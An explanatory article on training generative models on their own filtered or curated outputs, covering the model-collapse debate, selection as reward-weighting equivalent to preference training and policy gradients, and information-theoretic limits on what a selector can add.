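# Can a model improve by training on its own selected outputs?

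## What it means to train a model on its own selected outputs

Training on selected outputs is a way to improve a generative model using what it produces. The model generates many candidate outputs, a person or program picks the good ones, and further training on those makes similar outputs more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, want to know whether this works because the supply of human writing is limited. The research institute Epoch AI has predicted that new text for training will run out between 2026 and 2032, according to Communications of the ACM. Researchers disagree about what happens when models train on model outputs instead, and much of the disagreement depends on whether the outputs are selected first.

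In mathematical terms a generative model is a probability distribution over possible outputs. Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible reply y. It builds the reply out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

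Sampling means drawing a reply at random according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can yield a different reply each time. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make a given set of examples more probable. Developers first train a model on a very large collection of text or images. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the examples are the model's own outputs. Each output gets a numerical reward, and training raises the probability of outputs with high rewards and lowers the probability of the rest. In these terms, a model improves at a task when probability shifts from bad outputs to good ones.

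### The loop

For example, a small language model might solve 17 × 24 + 9 correctly, with the answer 417, about one time in five. A developer samples sixteen worked solutions, and three of them end in 417. A short program compares each final number with the known answer, keeps those three and discards the other thirteen. Fine-tuning the model on the three raises the probability of the steps they contain. The developer then samples again from the updated model, and perhaps five or six of the next sixteen solutions are correct. In practice, developers run this cycle over thousands of problems at once, because a single problem might teach the model little more than to write "417".

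Any improvement has to come from selecting which solutions to keep. Sixteen unfiltered solutions contain right and wrong answers in roughly the proportion the model already produces, so a model that fitted all sixteen exactly would, on average, keep its old success rate.

Even here, the program can select a flawed solution. One of the three solutions might state that 17 × 24 = 398 and then that 398 + 9 = 417, two errors that cancel. The program accepts it because the final answer is correct, and fine-tuning then reinforces the incorrect steps along with the correct ones.

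The generator is the model that produces the candidates, and the selector is whatever decides which ones to keep. A verifier is a selector that marks outputs as right or wrong. An oracle is a verifier that makes no mistakes, usually because it has the correct answers. The program above is an oracle for final answers, but it does not check the reasoning. Rejection sampling means drawing many outputs for one prompt and keeping only those the selector accepts. Best-of-n means drawing n outputs and keeping the highest-scoring one.

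People select outputs for training, often without meaning to. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each prompt. Users ask for a larger version of their favourite, and a public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures. A reward model, which learns from human or AI judgements to score outputs, can also do the selecting. Where a task has a testable result, a program can check the outputs, for example by running a piece of code to see whether it works. A generator can also select from its own outputs. Yunzhen Feng of New York University described to Communications of the ACM experiments in which a language model rated text by its own internal confidence, so that low-scoring outputs could be discarded and the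 best of several attempts kept. Feng said that the results varied from case to case, and that ratings from other models or from people improved them.

Selectors also differ in how much information they provide. Keeping or discarding an output is the least informative kind of annotation. A ranking shows which of two acceptable outputs is better, and a score shows by how much. A correction provides the most information because it can supply a step that the model did not produce, as when someone replaces "398" with "408" in the faulty solution. Curated synthetic data is the general name for model outputs that have been filtered, ranked, scored or corrected before training.

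Self-improvement is a model's gain from training on its own outputs, with no stronger model to copy. In distillation, one model trains on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Both use synthetic data, but distillation can produce a gain without selection, because the stronger model's outputs carry abilities that the weaker one lacked. In self-improvement, the generator could already produce everything in the outputs, so any new information has to come from the selector. A case is borderline if a much stronger model judges the outputs, because the model then trains on its own outputs but a teacher sets the standard for selecting them.

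### The dispute over model collapse

The public argument began with images, after OpenAI introduced the image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022. Critics predicted that generated pictures would pollute the internet, where developers gather their training data, and make better models difficult or impossible to train. Gwern Branwen's essay *Model Collapse Won't Happen* (2022) rejected this prediction on several grounds. Branwen argued that media on the internet were never natural, since cameras process them, editors retouch them and people choose which ones to post. Billions of human-made images also remained uncollected. Finally, if an error is consistent enough for a critic to notice, as DALL·E 2's malformed hands were, a later model can learn it as one style among others without treating it as how hands normally look.

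Gwern's remaining argument was about selection. Critics had dismissed the best DALL·E 2 pictures as cherry-picked. Gwern replied that people cherry-pick human work even more heavily, and that the picking makes the pictures useful for training because "it is easier to recognize good samples than to create them". On this view, people who share the good outputs and mock the bad ones are labelling data for the next model. *Model Collapse Won’t Happen* reports no experiments, and some of its arguments are weaker than others. A surplus of images does not relieve a shortage of text, and the claim that recognising is easier than creating is plausible for deformed hands but much less obvious for, say, a long legal argument. A later post on the same site, *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, goes further, arguing that there is no sharp line between training on old outputs and the kind of reinforcement learning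 behind AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself.

The critics' best-known evidence came two years after the first post, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). The paper named model collapse, a degenerative process in which each generation of models trains on data from the one before. The models first lose rare outputs, the tails of the distribution. Later they converge on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original and often has much less variety. The main cause is that each model learns from a finite sample, which can miss rare outputs. If the arithmetic model solves the problem by an unusual but valid method once in a hundred attempts, sixteen samples will miss that method about 85% of the time. When they do, a model that fits those samples exactly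 will never produce it again. If this repeats for long enough with a fixed sample size, only one output is left. The limits of the model and the training procedure add further errors.

Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. After fine-tuning the model on the real text, the researchers cut that text into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64, and trained the next generation on the continuations. They measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts real text. Perplexity rose from about 20 to 28 over the generations when they kept none of the original data, but performance degraded only slightly when they kept a random tenth of it in every round. In one example, the ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers with text about jackrabbits with tails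 of various colours.

The decline was real but more modest than the word "collapse" suggests, since the same model scored 115 before any fine-tuning. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) pointed out that in an earlier version of the experiment, perplexity rose, fell back and then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above its starting value. They also counted eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Under some, any loss of quality counts as collapse, while others require the error to grow without limit, so two groups could look at the same graph and disagree about whether a model had collapsed.

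In their main setting, Shumailov and colleagues discarded the old data in every round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the old data are kept. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and sampled an equally large set of new stories from each model. They then either replaced the previous data with the new stories or added the new stories to it. The table gives the error on held-out stories (cross-entropy, lower is better).

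| Model (parameters) | First model | Fourth model, data replaced | Fourth model, data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (9 million) | 1.82 | 2.39 | 1.74 |
| Llama 2 (12 million) | 2.06 | 2.72 | 1.94 |
| Llama 2 (42 million) | 1.90 | 2.52 | 1.76 |
| Llama 2 (126 million) | 1.71 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

The models that trained on the growing pile also had more data and more training steps, which could have flattered them. To check this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues gave the GPT-2 model a purely synthetic dataset that grew at the same rate, and its error still rose, to 2.18. So the original stories made the difference. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those stories, so the "real" data of this experiment were themselves model outputs, and the first model in each series was a case of distillation.)

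For linear regression the contrast has an exact form. Let d be the number of input variables, T the number of data points per round, σ² the variance of the noise that each round adds, and n the number of rounds. For the case where new data replace old, earlier work had shown that the expected error is

σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n,

which grows forever. Where data accumulate, Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that the factor n gives way to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², a sum that never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The i-th round supplies only a fraction 1/i of the pile, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks with the square of that fraction.

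Later work has mostly supported this reply, but has also found exceptions. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison in three settings that Shumailov and colleagues had used, including fine-tuning with Google's Gemma 2 models. Models collapsed when new data replaced the old, but not when data accumulated. When the researchers kept each training set the same size by sampling from the accumulated data, quality declined, but slowly. The two teams overlap heavily, so this is not fully independent confirmation. In the image experiment of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, however, error rose slowly even with accumulation. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) gives artificial but valid examples in which models collapse arbitrarily fast even though data accumulates. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks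 of models that learn from one another, and attributes collapse to unstable data sources rather than to synthetic data as such.

Neither side tested Gwern's argument about selection, because nobody in these experiments judged the outputs. Shumailov and colleagues wrote of "indiscriminate" use of generated content. Their method of generating text favoured continuations to which the model already assigned high probability, so it filtered for probability rather than quality. Gerstgrasser and colleagues called their set-up, in which synthetic data is dumped on the internet uncontrollably, "maximally pessimistic", and left human filtering to future work. Ferbach and colleagues pointed out that the earlier literature had omitted selection. They proved, under idealised assumptions, that retraining on outputs people prefer raises the average reward but reduces variety. Even Yarin Gal, a co-author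 of the *Nature* paper, told Communications of the ACM that some curation happens naturally, since people do not post everything their chatbots write.

The accumulation result shows only that keeping old data in the training set can prevent a model from getting worse. Advocates of selection want a model to improve round after round by training on its own outputs. Pablo Villalobos of Epoch AI called such improvement "the opposite of model collapse" and was not yet sure it was possible.

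### The argument for selection

The case that it is possible rests on four premises.

1. Training on selected outputs moves the model toward them. Fine-tuning on three correct solutions has to make correct solutions more probable in general, and not only those three strings of text.
2. Good outputs occur often enough for sampling to find them. Had none of the sixteen attempts reached 417, the program would have had nothing to keep. The probability that a generator already gives to good outputs is its coverage.
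3. The selector can recognise good outputs. It need not be perfect, but its errors must not be so frequent, or so systematic, that training reinforces the wrong thing, as it would if most of the accepted solutions contained cancelling mistakes.
4. The gains survive repetition and carry over to other tasks. One good round of arithmetic is possible without this premise. A model that keeps improving through the tenth round, or that also becomes better at physics problems, is not.

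## Why training on selected outputs works like a gradient

The first premise is that training on selected outputs moves the model toward them. We can prove this in two ways. In the population view, we treat the model as a distribution and calculate how a round of selection and retraining changes it, assuming unlimited samples and a model that can learn any distribution. In the training view, we show that reinforcement learning would have made the same small adjustment to the model's weights.

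### Selection as a change in the distribution

Ferbach and colleagues start from a person who picks one picture out of several. Fix a prompt, and let p(y) be the probability that the model produces output y. The model produces K outputs independently. The curator attaches a reward r(y) to each output and picks with probability proportional to the weight w(y) = e^r(y), so the chance of picking the first output is

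w(y₁) / (w(y₁) + w(y₂) + … + w(y_K)).

The curator usually, but not always, picks the better outputs. The developer then retrains the model on only those picks. If the model can represent any distribution and sees unlimited picks, it maximizes their average log-probability by matching their distribution exactly. How often the curator picks each output therefore determines the new model's distribution.

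Any of the K places could hold y, each does so with probability p(y), and y then competes with the K − 1 other outputs:

p_next(y) = p(y) × E[ K × w(y) / (w(y) + w(y₂) + … + w(y_K)) ],

where E averages over the competitors. When K is large, the sum in the denominator comes close to K times the model's average weight. The two Ks cancel, which leaves

p_next(y) = p(y) × e^r(y) / E[e^r].

Retraining therefore multiplies the probability of each output by its weight divided by the average weight. Outputs with above-average weight become more likely, and those with below-average weight become less likely.

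The change is smaller when K is small. The fraction inside the average is at most 1, so no output's probability can grow more than K-fold in a round. This is because the curator can pick only from the model's K draws, which contain K × p(y) copies of y on average. With K = 4, an output that appears once in a thousand attempts can reach at most four in a thousand after one round, however strongly the curator prefers it.

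For example, suppose a chatbot gives short replies 60% of the time, detailed replies 30% of the time and polished replies 10% of the time, and these replies have weights of 1, 2 and 4. A curator who compares a polished reply with a short one picks the polished one four times in five. The average weight is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.6, so for large K the share of polished replies rises from 10% to 25% (0.1 × 4 / 1.6).

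| | Short (weight 1) | Detailed (weight 2) | Polished (weight 4) | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 1.60 |
| One round, K = 2 | 0.504 | 0.350 | 0.146 | 1.79 |
| One round, K = 4 | 0.442 | 0.371 | 0.187 | 1.93 |
| One round, very large K | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 2.125 |
| Two rounds, very large K | 0.176 | 0.353 | 0.471 | 2.76 |

For large K, each round raises the average weight by the variance of the weights divided by their mean. The new average is E[w²] / E[w], and subtracting the old average E[w] leaves Var(w) / E[w]. In this example, the gain is 0.84 / 1.6 = 0.525, which takes the average from 1.6 to 2.125. The next round gains more, about 0.64, because the replies are now spread more evenly across the three kinds, which increases the variance.

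For any K, Ferbach and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gain:

E_next[w] ≥ E[w] + (K − 1)/K × Var(w) / w_max,

where w_max is the highest weight that any output can have. For four-way choices in the example, the bound guarantees a gain of 0.16, and the true gain is 0.33. The proof compares the outputs in a batch two at a time. Each pair with unequal weights adds to the gain in proportion to the squared difference, and pairs with equal weights add nothing. (The printed proof has its inequality signs the wrong way round, but the result is correct.) If all of a model's outputs are equally good in the curator's eyes, selection has nothing to work with.

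A filter can also select outputs without comparing them. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) restates the classical rejection-sampling result that a filter that accepts each output independently, with probability w(y) / w_max, produces exactly the large-K distribution. In the example, the filter would accept a quarter of the short replies, half of the detailed ones and all of the polished ones. Out of 100 replies, it would keep 15 short, 15 detailed and 10 polished, the same proportions as in the table. It would discard the other 60, and the discarded share grows as the weights become more unequal. A program that accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones is the extreme case, with weights of 1 and 0.

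### The link to preference training

Repeated rounds multiply the weights together. After t rounds with large K, the probability of y is proportional to p₀(y) × e^(t × r(y)), where p₀ is the original model. For t = 2 the three kinds of reply have relative shares of 0.6 × 1, 0.3 × 4 and 0.1 × 16, which gives the last row of the table.

Developers reach the same distribution by a different route when they train chatbots on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they first fit a reward model to people's choices and then look for the model π that maximises

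E[r] − β × KL(π ‖ p₀).

The KL divergence KL(π ‖ p₀) is the average of log(π(y) / p₀(y)) over outputs drawn from π. It measures how far the new model has moved from the original, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The solution is proportional to p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β). So t rounds of curation are equivalent to preference training with β = 1/t, although nobody fits a reward model or calculates a penalty. The equivalence is exact only for very large K. Because β = 1/t, the penalty weakens with every round, and after ten rounds its weight is a tenth of what it was after one.

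*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) derives the same path for outputs scored by a program and shows why selection resembles a gradient. As the strength of selection, a, grows continuously from zero, the model's distribution is proportional to p₀(y) × e^(a × r(y)), and the average reward rises with a at a rate equal to the variance of the reward. Variance is never negative, so more selection never lowers the average reward, which stops rising only when all the remaining outputs score the same.

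### Selection as a step of training

In practice, a developer adjusts the model's internal numbers a little at a time rather than replacing one distribution with another. The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, lists how fast the quantity changes as each of those numbers changes, and a training step moves the numbers in the direction of the gradient. When a developer fine-tunes on accepted outputs, each step follows the average of ∇ log p(y) over those outputs, where p(y) is the probability that the model produces output y.

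Reinforcement learning aims to raise the expected reward J, the sum of p(y) × R(y) over all outputs. Because ∇p(y) = p(y) × ∇ log p(y), the gradient of the expected reward is

∇J = E[ R(y) × ∇ log p(y) ].

This is the policy gradient, and the simplest algorithm that estimates it from samples is called REINFORCE. Now let the reward be 1 for accepted outputs and 0 for rejected ones. The rejected outputs drop out of the average, leaving

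∇J = s × E[ ∇ log p(y), over accepted outputs only ],

where s is the share of outputs that the selector accepts. Apart from the factor s, this is the fine-tuning gradient. As Kim and Barke (2026), in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, point out, the identity holds for every batch as well as on average. If a program accepts three solutions out of sixteen, the REINFORCE gradient is exactly 3/16 of the fine-tuning gradient. Both point in the same direction, and a larger step size makes up the difference in length.

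A toy model with one adjustable number, z, shows the size of a step. Its success rate is s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which starts at 0.2, as in the previous section's arithmetic model. The gradient of log s is 1 − s, or 0.8, so a fine-tuning step of size one adds 0.8 to z and raises the success rate to about 0.36. The gradient of the success rate itself is s(1 − s), or 0.16, which is a fifth of 0.8, consistent with the identity. This is also the variance of a reward that equals 1 with probability s and 0 otherwise, so the variance again determines how fast the model improves. The population formula would take this model to 100% in one round, because it describes training that continues until the model fits the accepted outputs perfectly.

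With more than one problem, the factor s also affects the gradient's direction. Suppose a model solves an easy problem 12 times in 16 attempts and a hard one once in 16. If the developer pools the thirteen accepted solutions, fine-tuning still follows the policy gradient, but twelve of the thirteen come from the easy problem. If the developer instead averages within each problem and then weights the problems equally, the combined gradient points in a different direction. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) treats the tilt toward easy prompts as a defect of drawing the same number of samples for every prompt.

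### What happens when the samples are old

The identity assumes that the outputs come from the current model. This is no longer quite true after the first step, and many developers take thousands of steps on one batch of accepted outputs. Kim and Barke show that if the outputs came from a different distribution q, fine-tuning on the accepted ones follows the policy gradient of a distorted reward, R(y) × q(y) / p(y).

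In one example, a problem has two right answers, which the model gives with probabilities 0.01 and 0.04. A sampler that uses hints gives them with probabilities 0.10 and 0.02. The checking program scores both answers 1, but training behaves as if the model's rarer answer were worth 10 (0.10/0.01) and its more common one 0.5 (0.02/0.04). In one simulation, the sampler favoured outputs worth half a point over outputs worth a full point, and training without a correction got stuck at half a point. The distortion can also help. In an experiment with a small language model on mathematics problems it rarely solved, ordinary reinforcement learning narrowed to the few problems with early successes, while sampling with guidance exposed the model to more varied problems.

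When a developer reuses accepted outputs, q is the model as it was at the start. If training doubles the probability of an accepted output, that output's effective reward halves. The updates therefore shrink as the model learns, and they stop when the model matches the distribution of the accepted outputs. However, an accepted output to which the model gives a very low probability has a very large effect on the update, which *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) identifies as a weakness of ordinary fine-tuning.

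Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same situation in terms of a lower bound. The derivation, which Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) restate in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, uses the ratio u(y) = p(y) / q(y), which records how much training has changed the probability of each output. The expected reward of the current model is the average of R(y) × u(y) over the old samples. For any positive number, u ≥ 1 + log u, with equality only at u = 1. Substituting this gives

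J ≥ s × (1 + the average of log p(y) − log q(y) over accepted outputs),

where s is now the share of old samples that the selector accepted. Only log p(y) depends on the model being trained, so fine-tuning on accepted outputs raises the right-hand side as far as it can.

At the start of training, u = 1 for every output and the bound equals the true expected reward. Raising the bound above this starting value guarantees that the true reward also ends up above it. But the guarantee weakens as the model moves away from its starting point. If the success rate starts at 0.2 and every right answer becomes twice as likely, the true success rate is 0.40 and the bound is 0.34. If every right answer becomes five times as likely, the true success rate is 1, but the bound is only 0.52. Late in training, a change that raises the bound further may lower the true reward.

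One remedy is to draw new samples from the current model, which makes the bound exact again at that model. Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020) argued in *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data* that many reinforcement learning algorithms likewise alternate between finding good data and imitating it, and that imitation is the easy part.

Qin and Springenberg instead keep the old data and weight each accepted output by u(y), a ratio that is larger for outputs that have become more likely. An exact ratio would cancel the distortion and restore the policy gradient. In practice the ratio can become extreme, and *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that they keep it between 0.2 and 1.8. Qin and Springenberg report 66.7% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems for American high-school students. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* found that their variant trained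 about as steadily as its own method but ended with worse results.

Reweighting by the model's own probabilities also carries a risk, because the more likely an output becomes, the more it counts, which makes it more likely still. Zhu and colleagues tested a related method, dynamic fine-tuning, which weights each example by the probability that the current model gives it. On mathematics, with 10,000 training examples, it raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B by 15 points, compared with 4 for ordinary fine-tuning. On medical questions, it lowered the score of LLaMA-2-7B by about 2 points, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it by 2. Adding a KL penalty that held the medical model near its original distribution turned the loss into a gain of more than 10 points. The training examples came from existing datasets, so these results are evidence about the reweighting but not about the whole loop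 of training a model on its own selected outputs.

### Two directions of KL divergence

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning begin with the same step but can produce different final models. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) defines a target distribution by removing every wrong output from the original model's distribution and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Right answers keep their original relative frequencies.

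Fine-tuning on accepted samples from the original model minimises the forward KL divergence, KL(target ‖ model). This divergence averages log(target / model) over the target's outputs, so it becomes very large if the model gives very little probability to any method that the target contains. Training therefore pushes the model to cover every correct method, and a model of limited capacity may put some probability on wrong answers as a result. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse divergence, KL(model ‖ target), for a slightly softened version of the target. This divergence averages log(model / target) over the model's own outputs, so it increases sharply when the model produces something that the target excludes, but only a little when the model drops a correct method.

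Kruszewski and colleagues built a training method that moves gradually between the forward and reverse divergences, and tried it on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Settings near the forward divergence gave the highest share of theorems solved at least once in 256 attempts, while those near the reverse divergence gave the highest success rate on a single attempt.

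Shu and colleagues extend the forward-KL result to any set of weights. If outputs come from a sampler q and each has weight w, fine-tuning fits the distribution proportional to q × w. A strict filter therefore overshoots the optimum of preference training. If a model is right half the time and the penalty β = 1, that optimum is right 73% of the time, but the target of training on only the right answers is 100%.

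They tested whether this matters in practice by training Qwen3-8B on fixed batches of its own solutions and changing only how much weight each solution got. Weighting by the reward means keeping only the correct solutions when the check is right-or-wrong. This raised accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 55.8% to 58.4%. Weights proportional to e^(r/β), which let wrong answers keep some influence, raised it to 62.0%. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, accuracy was 87.7% before training, 89.2% with reward weights and 90.7% with exponential weights. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences could be chance, especially the smaller gap between the two weightings on GSM8K.

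### What the rejected outputs could have taught

Filtering gives every accepted output a weight of 1 and ignores the rest, which *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) calls inefficient. With unlimited fresh samples, ignoring the rejected outputs would lose nothing. Probabilities always sum to one, so ∇ log p(y) averages to zero over outputs sampled from the model, and subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the expected gradient. For example, subtracting the success rate s gives accepted outputs a weight of 1 − s and rejected ones a weight of −s.

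The two schemes differ if, say, fifteen of sixteen samples are right. The filter makes all fifteen correct solutions more likely, including any quirks they contain. Subtracting the success rate, s, gives each correct solution a weight of 1/16 and the single failure a weight of −15/16, so the model mostly learns what to avoid. If all sixteen are right, the filter still reinforces them, while the other scheme makes no update. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies part of this correction to fine-tuning by giving each correct example a weight of 1 − s, which shifts training away from problems the model already solves.

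Discarding rejected samples seems to do little harm in practice. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that training on accepted samples alone matched or beat several more elaborate methods, including PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. It concluded that the value of rejected samples is "more nuanced than previously assumed", and proposed a variant that discards prompts whose samples are all right or all wrong.

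### Toward better outputs or only toward preferred ones

The reward r is whatever the selector favours, which may not be quality. If the selector favours the wrong things, the same formulas describe how the model gets worse.

The objection is correct, and the selection update gives it a precise form. Let g(y) be the true quality of an output. After one round with large K, its average changes by

Cov(g, w) / E[w],

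the covariance between quality and selection weight, divided by the average weight. Quality improves if, among the outputs that the model currently produces, the better ones tend to have higher weights. If the weight never falls as true quality rises, the covariance cannot be negative. *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (2026) proves a guarantee of this kind for a method that trains policies on imperfect recorded behaviour.

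A positive covariance in one round may not last. Suppose the short replies in the earlier example are accurate 50% of the time, the detailed ones 90% and the polished ones 40%. The model's average accuracy starts at 61% and rises to 62.5% after one round, because detailed replies replace some of the short ones. It then falls to 59% after the second round and 53% after the third, as polished replies take over. The curator's average weight rises throughout, from 1.6 to about 3.3, so a developer who watched only the curator's scores would see steady progress.

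Ferbach and colleagues also assume a single, fixed reward. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) extends the analysis to curators with different preferences and finds that retraining is stable in some settings and unstable in others. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) allows preferences to change along with the model. It also lists earlier findings that hostile curators can steer a model systematically away from what its users want, and that well-meant curation can backfire when several models interact. Selection still moves the model in all of these cases, so the first premise holds, but whether the model improves depends on the selector.

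### Where the assumptions fail

The population view assumes both unlimited capacity and unlimited samples. If a model with unlimited capacity were trained to convergence on only three accepted solutions, it would memorise them, giving each a probability of one third and every other output zero.

Real models avoid this partly because developers stop training early, and partly because every output depends on the same parameters. After a small training step, the log-probability of some other output y′ changes in proportion to the overlap (the dot product) between its gradient and the average gradient of the accepted outputs. A correct solution to a similar problem probably has a large overlap, so it becomes more likely even if the model never sampled it. This is how fine-tuning on a few solutions can teach a general method. It can also spread mistakes, because a wrong solution that shares most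 of its steps with a right one may become more likely too. The mathematics does not determine in advance which effect is larger.

Drawing too few samples causes a different problem. An acceptable output with probability p takes on the order of 1/p attempts to find, so a small batch can easily miss it. Shu and colleagues calculate that if the stored samples cover a share P of the ideal distribution, a model restricted to those samples falls short of the best achievable objective (reward minus KL penalty) by at least β × log(1/P). More passes over the same samples cannot reduce this shortfall, but new samples from an improved model can, provided that the original model gave the missing outputs some probability.

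## Whether selection can add anything the model did not already have

The second premise is that good outputs occur often enough for sampling to find them. But if the model can already produce a good output, training on it seems to teach the model nothing. The data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, appears to prove this. In *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, Li, Sun and Deng (2026) work out what the theorem implies for models that train on their own outputs.

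### The data processing inequality

The theorem concerns mutual information, I(X; Z), which measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X. The unit is the bit, and one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. Let X be the facts and rules that a task depends on, D the training data and Z the trained model. If the model learns about X only through the data, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D).

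The proof divides up the information that D and Z jointly hold about X in two ways:

I(X; D, Z) = I(X; D) + I(X; Z | D) = I(X; Z) + I(X; D | Z).

The upright bar means "given", so I(X; Z | D) is the information the model provides about X beyond what the data already provides. This is zero because the other ingredients of training, such as random starting weights, are unrelated to X. So I(X; Z) equals I(X; D) minus I(X; D | Z). Since I(X; D | Z) is never negative, I(X; Z) cannot exceed I(X; D).

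Now suppose that the current model, Z_t, writes all the training data for the next one. The next model learns about X only through those samples, and the same argument gives

I(X; Z_t+1) ≤ I(X; Z_t).

Suppose the arithmetic model gives 398 and 408 equal probability as the value of 17 × 24. Retraining it on whichever answer comes up more often will make it certain of one, but that answer is as likely to be 398 as 408. An answer key would supply the missing bit of information, which is that 408 is correct.

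Li and colleagues call a loop like this information-closed, and describe one from their own work. A judge model had to infer its own standards for grading chatbot replies, and then trained on its earlier verdicts. The replies stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer of them each round, until it rejected nearly everything. They give no figures for this case.

### What the selector brings in

A selector changes the bound. If S stands for the selector's judgements, then

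I(X; Z_t+1) ≤ I(X; Z_t) + I(X; S | Z_t).

The last term measures how much information the judgements add about the task beyond what the model already has. If it is positive, the loop is information-open. Answer keys, software tests and people's choices can all make a loop open. Li and colleagues also count judge models, if they stay fixed while the generator changes. However, a fixed judge adds information if it was trained on data that the generator lacked, whereas a fixed copy of the original generator can restore what later versions have lost but cannot take them beyond the original.

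The bound is an upper limit, so an open loop can still fail to improve the model. It also doesn't specify how much a selector can contribute. Recording which of n outputs someone picked takes at most log₂ n bits, which is 4 bits for n = 16 and 10 bits for n = 1,024. *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* uses the 1,024-output case as its example of how human selection can make an otherwise worthless output useful. These figures are upper limits on what a pick can reveal about quality, since a random pick takes just as many bits to record and reveals nothing about it.

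Another way to measure selection is by how far it moves the model's distribution. Suppose the selector always takes the highest-scoring of n outputs, and no two outputs have the same score. Place every output on a scale from 0 to 1, so that an output at position u beats a share u of everything the model produces. An output at u wins if the other n − 1 all fall below it, which has probability u^(n−1). Any of the n draws could be the winner, so selection multiplies the probability of an output at u by n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning outputs. The average of ln u over the winners is −1/n, which gives

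KL(best-of-n ‖ model) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Ties can only reduce the divergence. The natural logarithm gives the result in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

| Outputs per prompt | Bits to record the pick | KL divergence (nats) | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 1.84 | 2.65 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 5.93 | 8.56 |

The divergence is smaller than the number of bits needed to identify the pick because only the very best output becomes n times as likely. Returns also diminish quickly, since going from 16 samples to 1,024 takes 64 times as much sampling but only about triples the divergence.

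*Feeding a Model on its Own Outputs*, a 2023 blog post, connects the two measures. It defines the value of outside information as the average KL divergence by which that information moves the model. For the arithmetic model that is right one time in five, a verdict of "right" leaves only a fifth of the original probability, which moves the distribution by log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. A verdict of "wrong" leaves four fifths and moves it by 0.32 bits. The average, weighted by how often each verdict occurs, is 0.72 bits. For a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts, the average falls to 0.011 bits, because nearly every verdict is a predictable "wrong".

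Even on problems of medium difficulty, the verdicts carry little information. At 0.72 bits per verdict, sixteen verdicts on each of 10,000 problems come to about 14 kilobytes. That could plausibly be enough to teach a model which of its existing methods to rely on, but it is hard to see how it could teach a model mathematics from nothing.

People can comment on a model's outputs as well as choose among them, and *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* singles out comments that point out a mistake as especially valuable. It also notes that an old model's outputs may contain information that a new model's developer cannot get elsewhere. For example, if someone uses GPT-3 to write a blog post from a private database, the post may be the only public source of information about what the database held. That information comes from the old model's inputs, so the new model could gain from it without any selection.

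### Training as stored computation

The data processing inequality does not account for the computation needed to extract information. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so in the theorem's sense a record of excellent games adds no information to the rules, yet someone who knows the rules may still lose every game. *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* makes this point with Stockfish, a chess program that examines enormous numbers of possible continuations. A language model trained on Stockfish's games can learn to play fast chess fairly well without searching, because training stores the results of Stockfish's search in the model's weights. Similarly, a model that trains on the best of its own n attempts learns to do in one attempt what used to take n.

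Li and colleagues conclude that synthetic data improves a model only when the loop is open. This is true of the model's information about the task, but not necessarily of its accuracy, because a model may have enough information to answer a question and still usually answer it wrongly.

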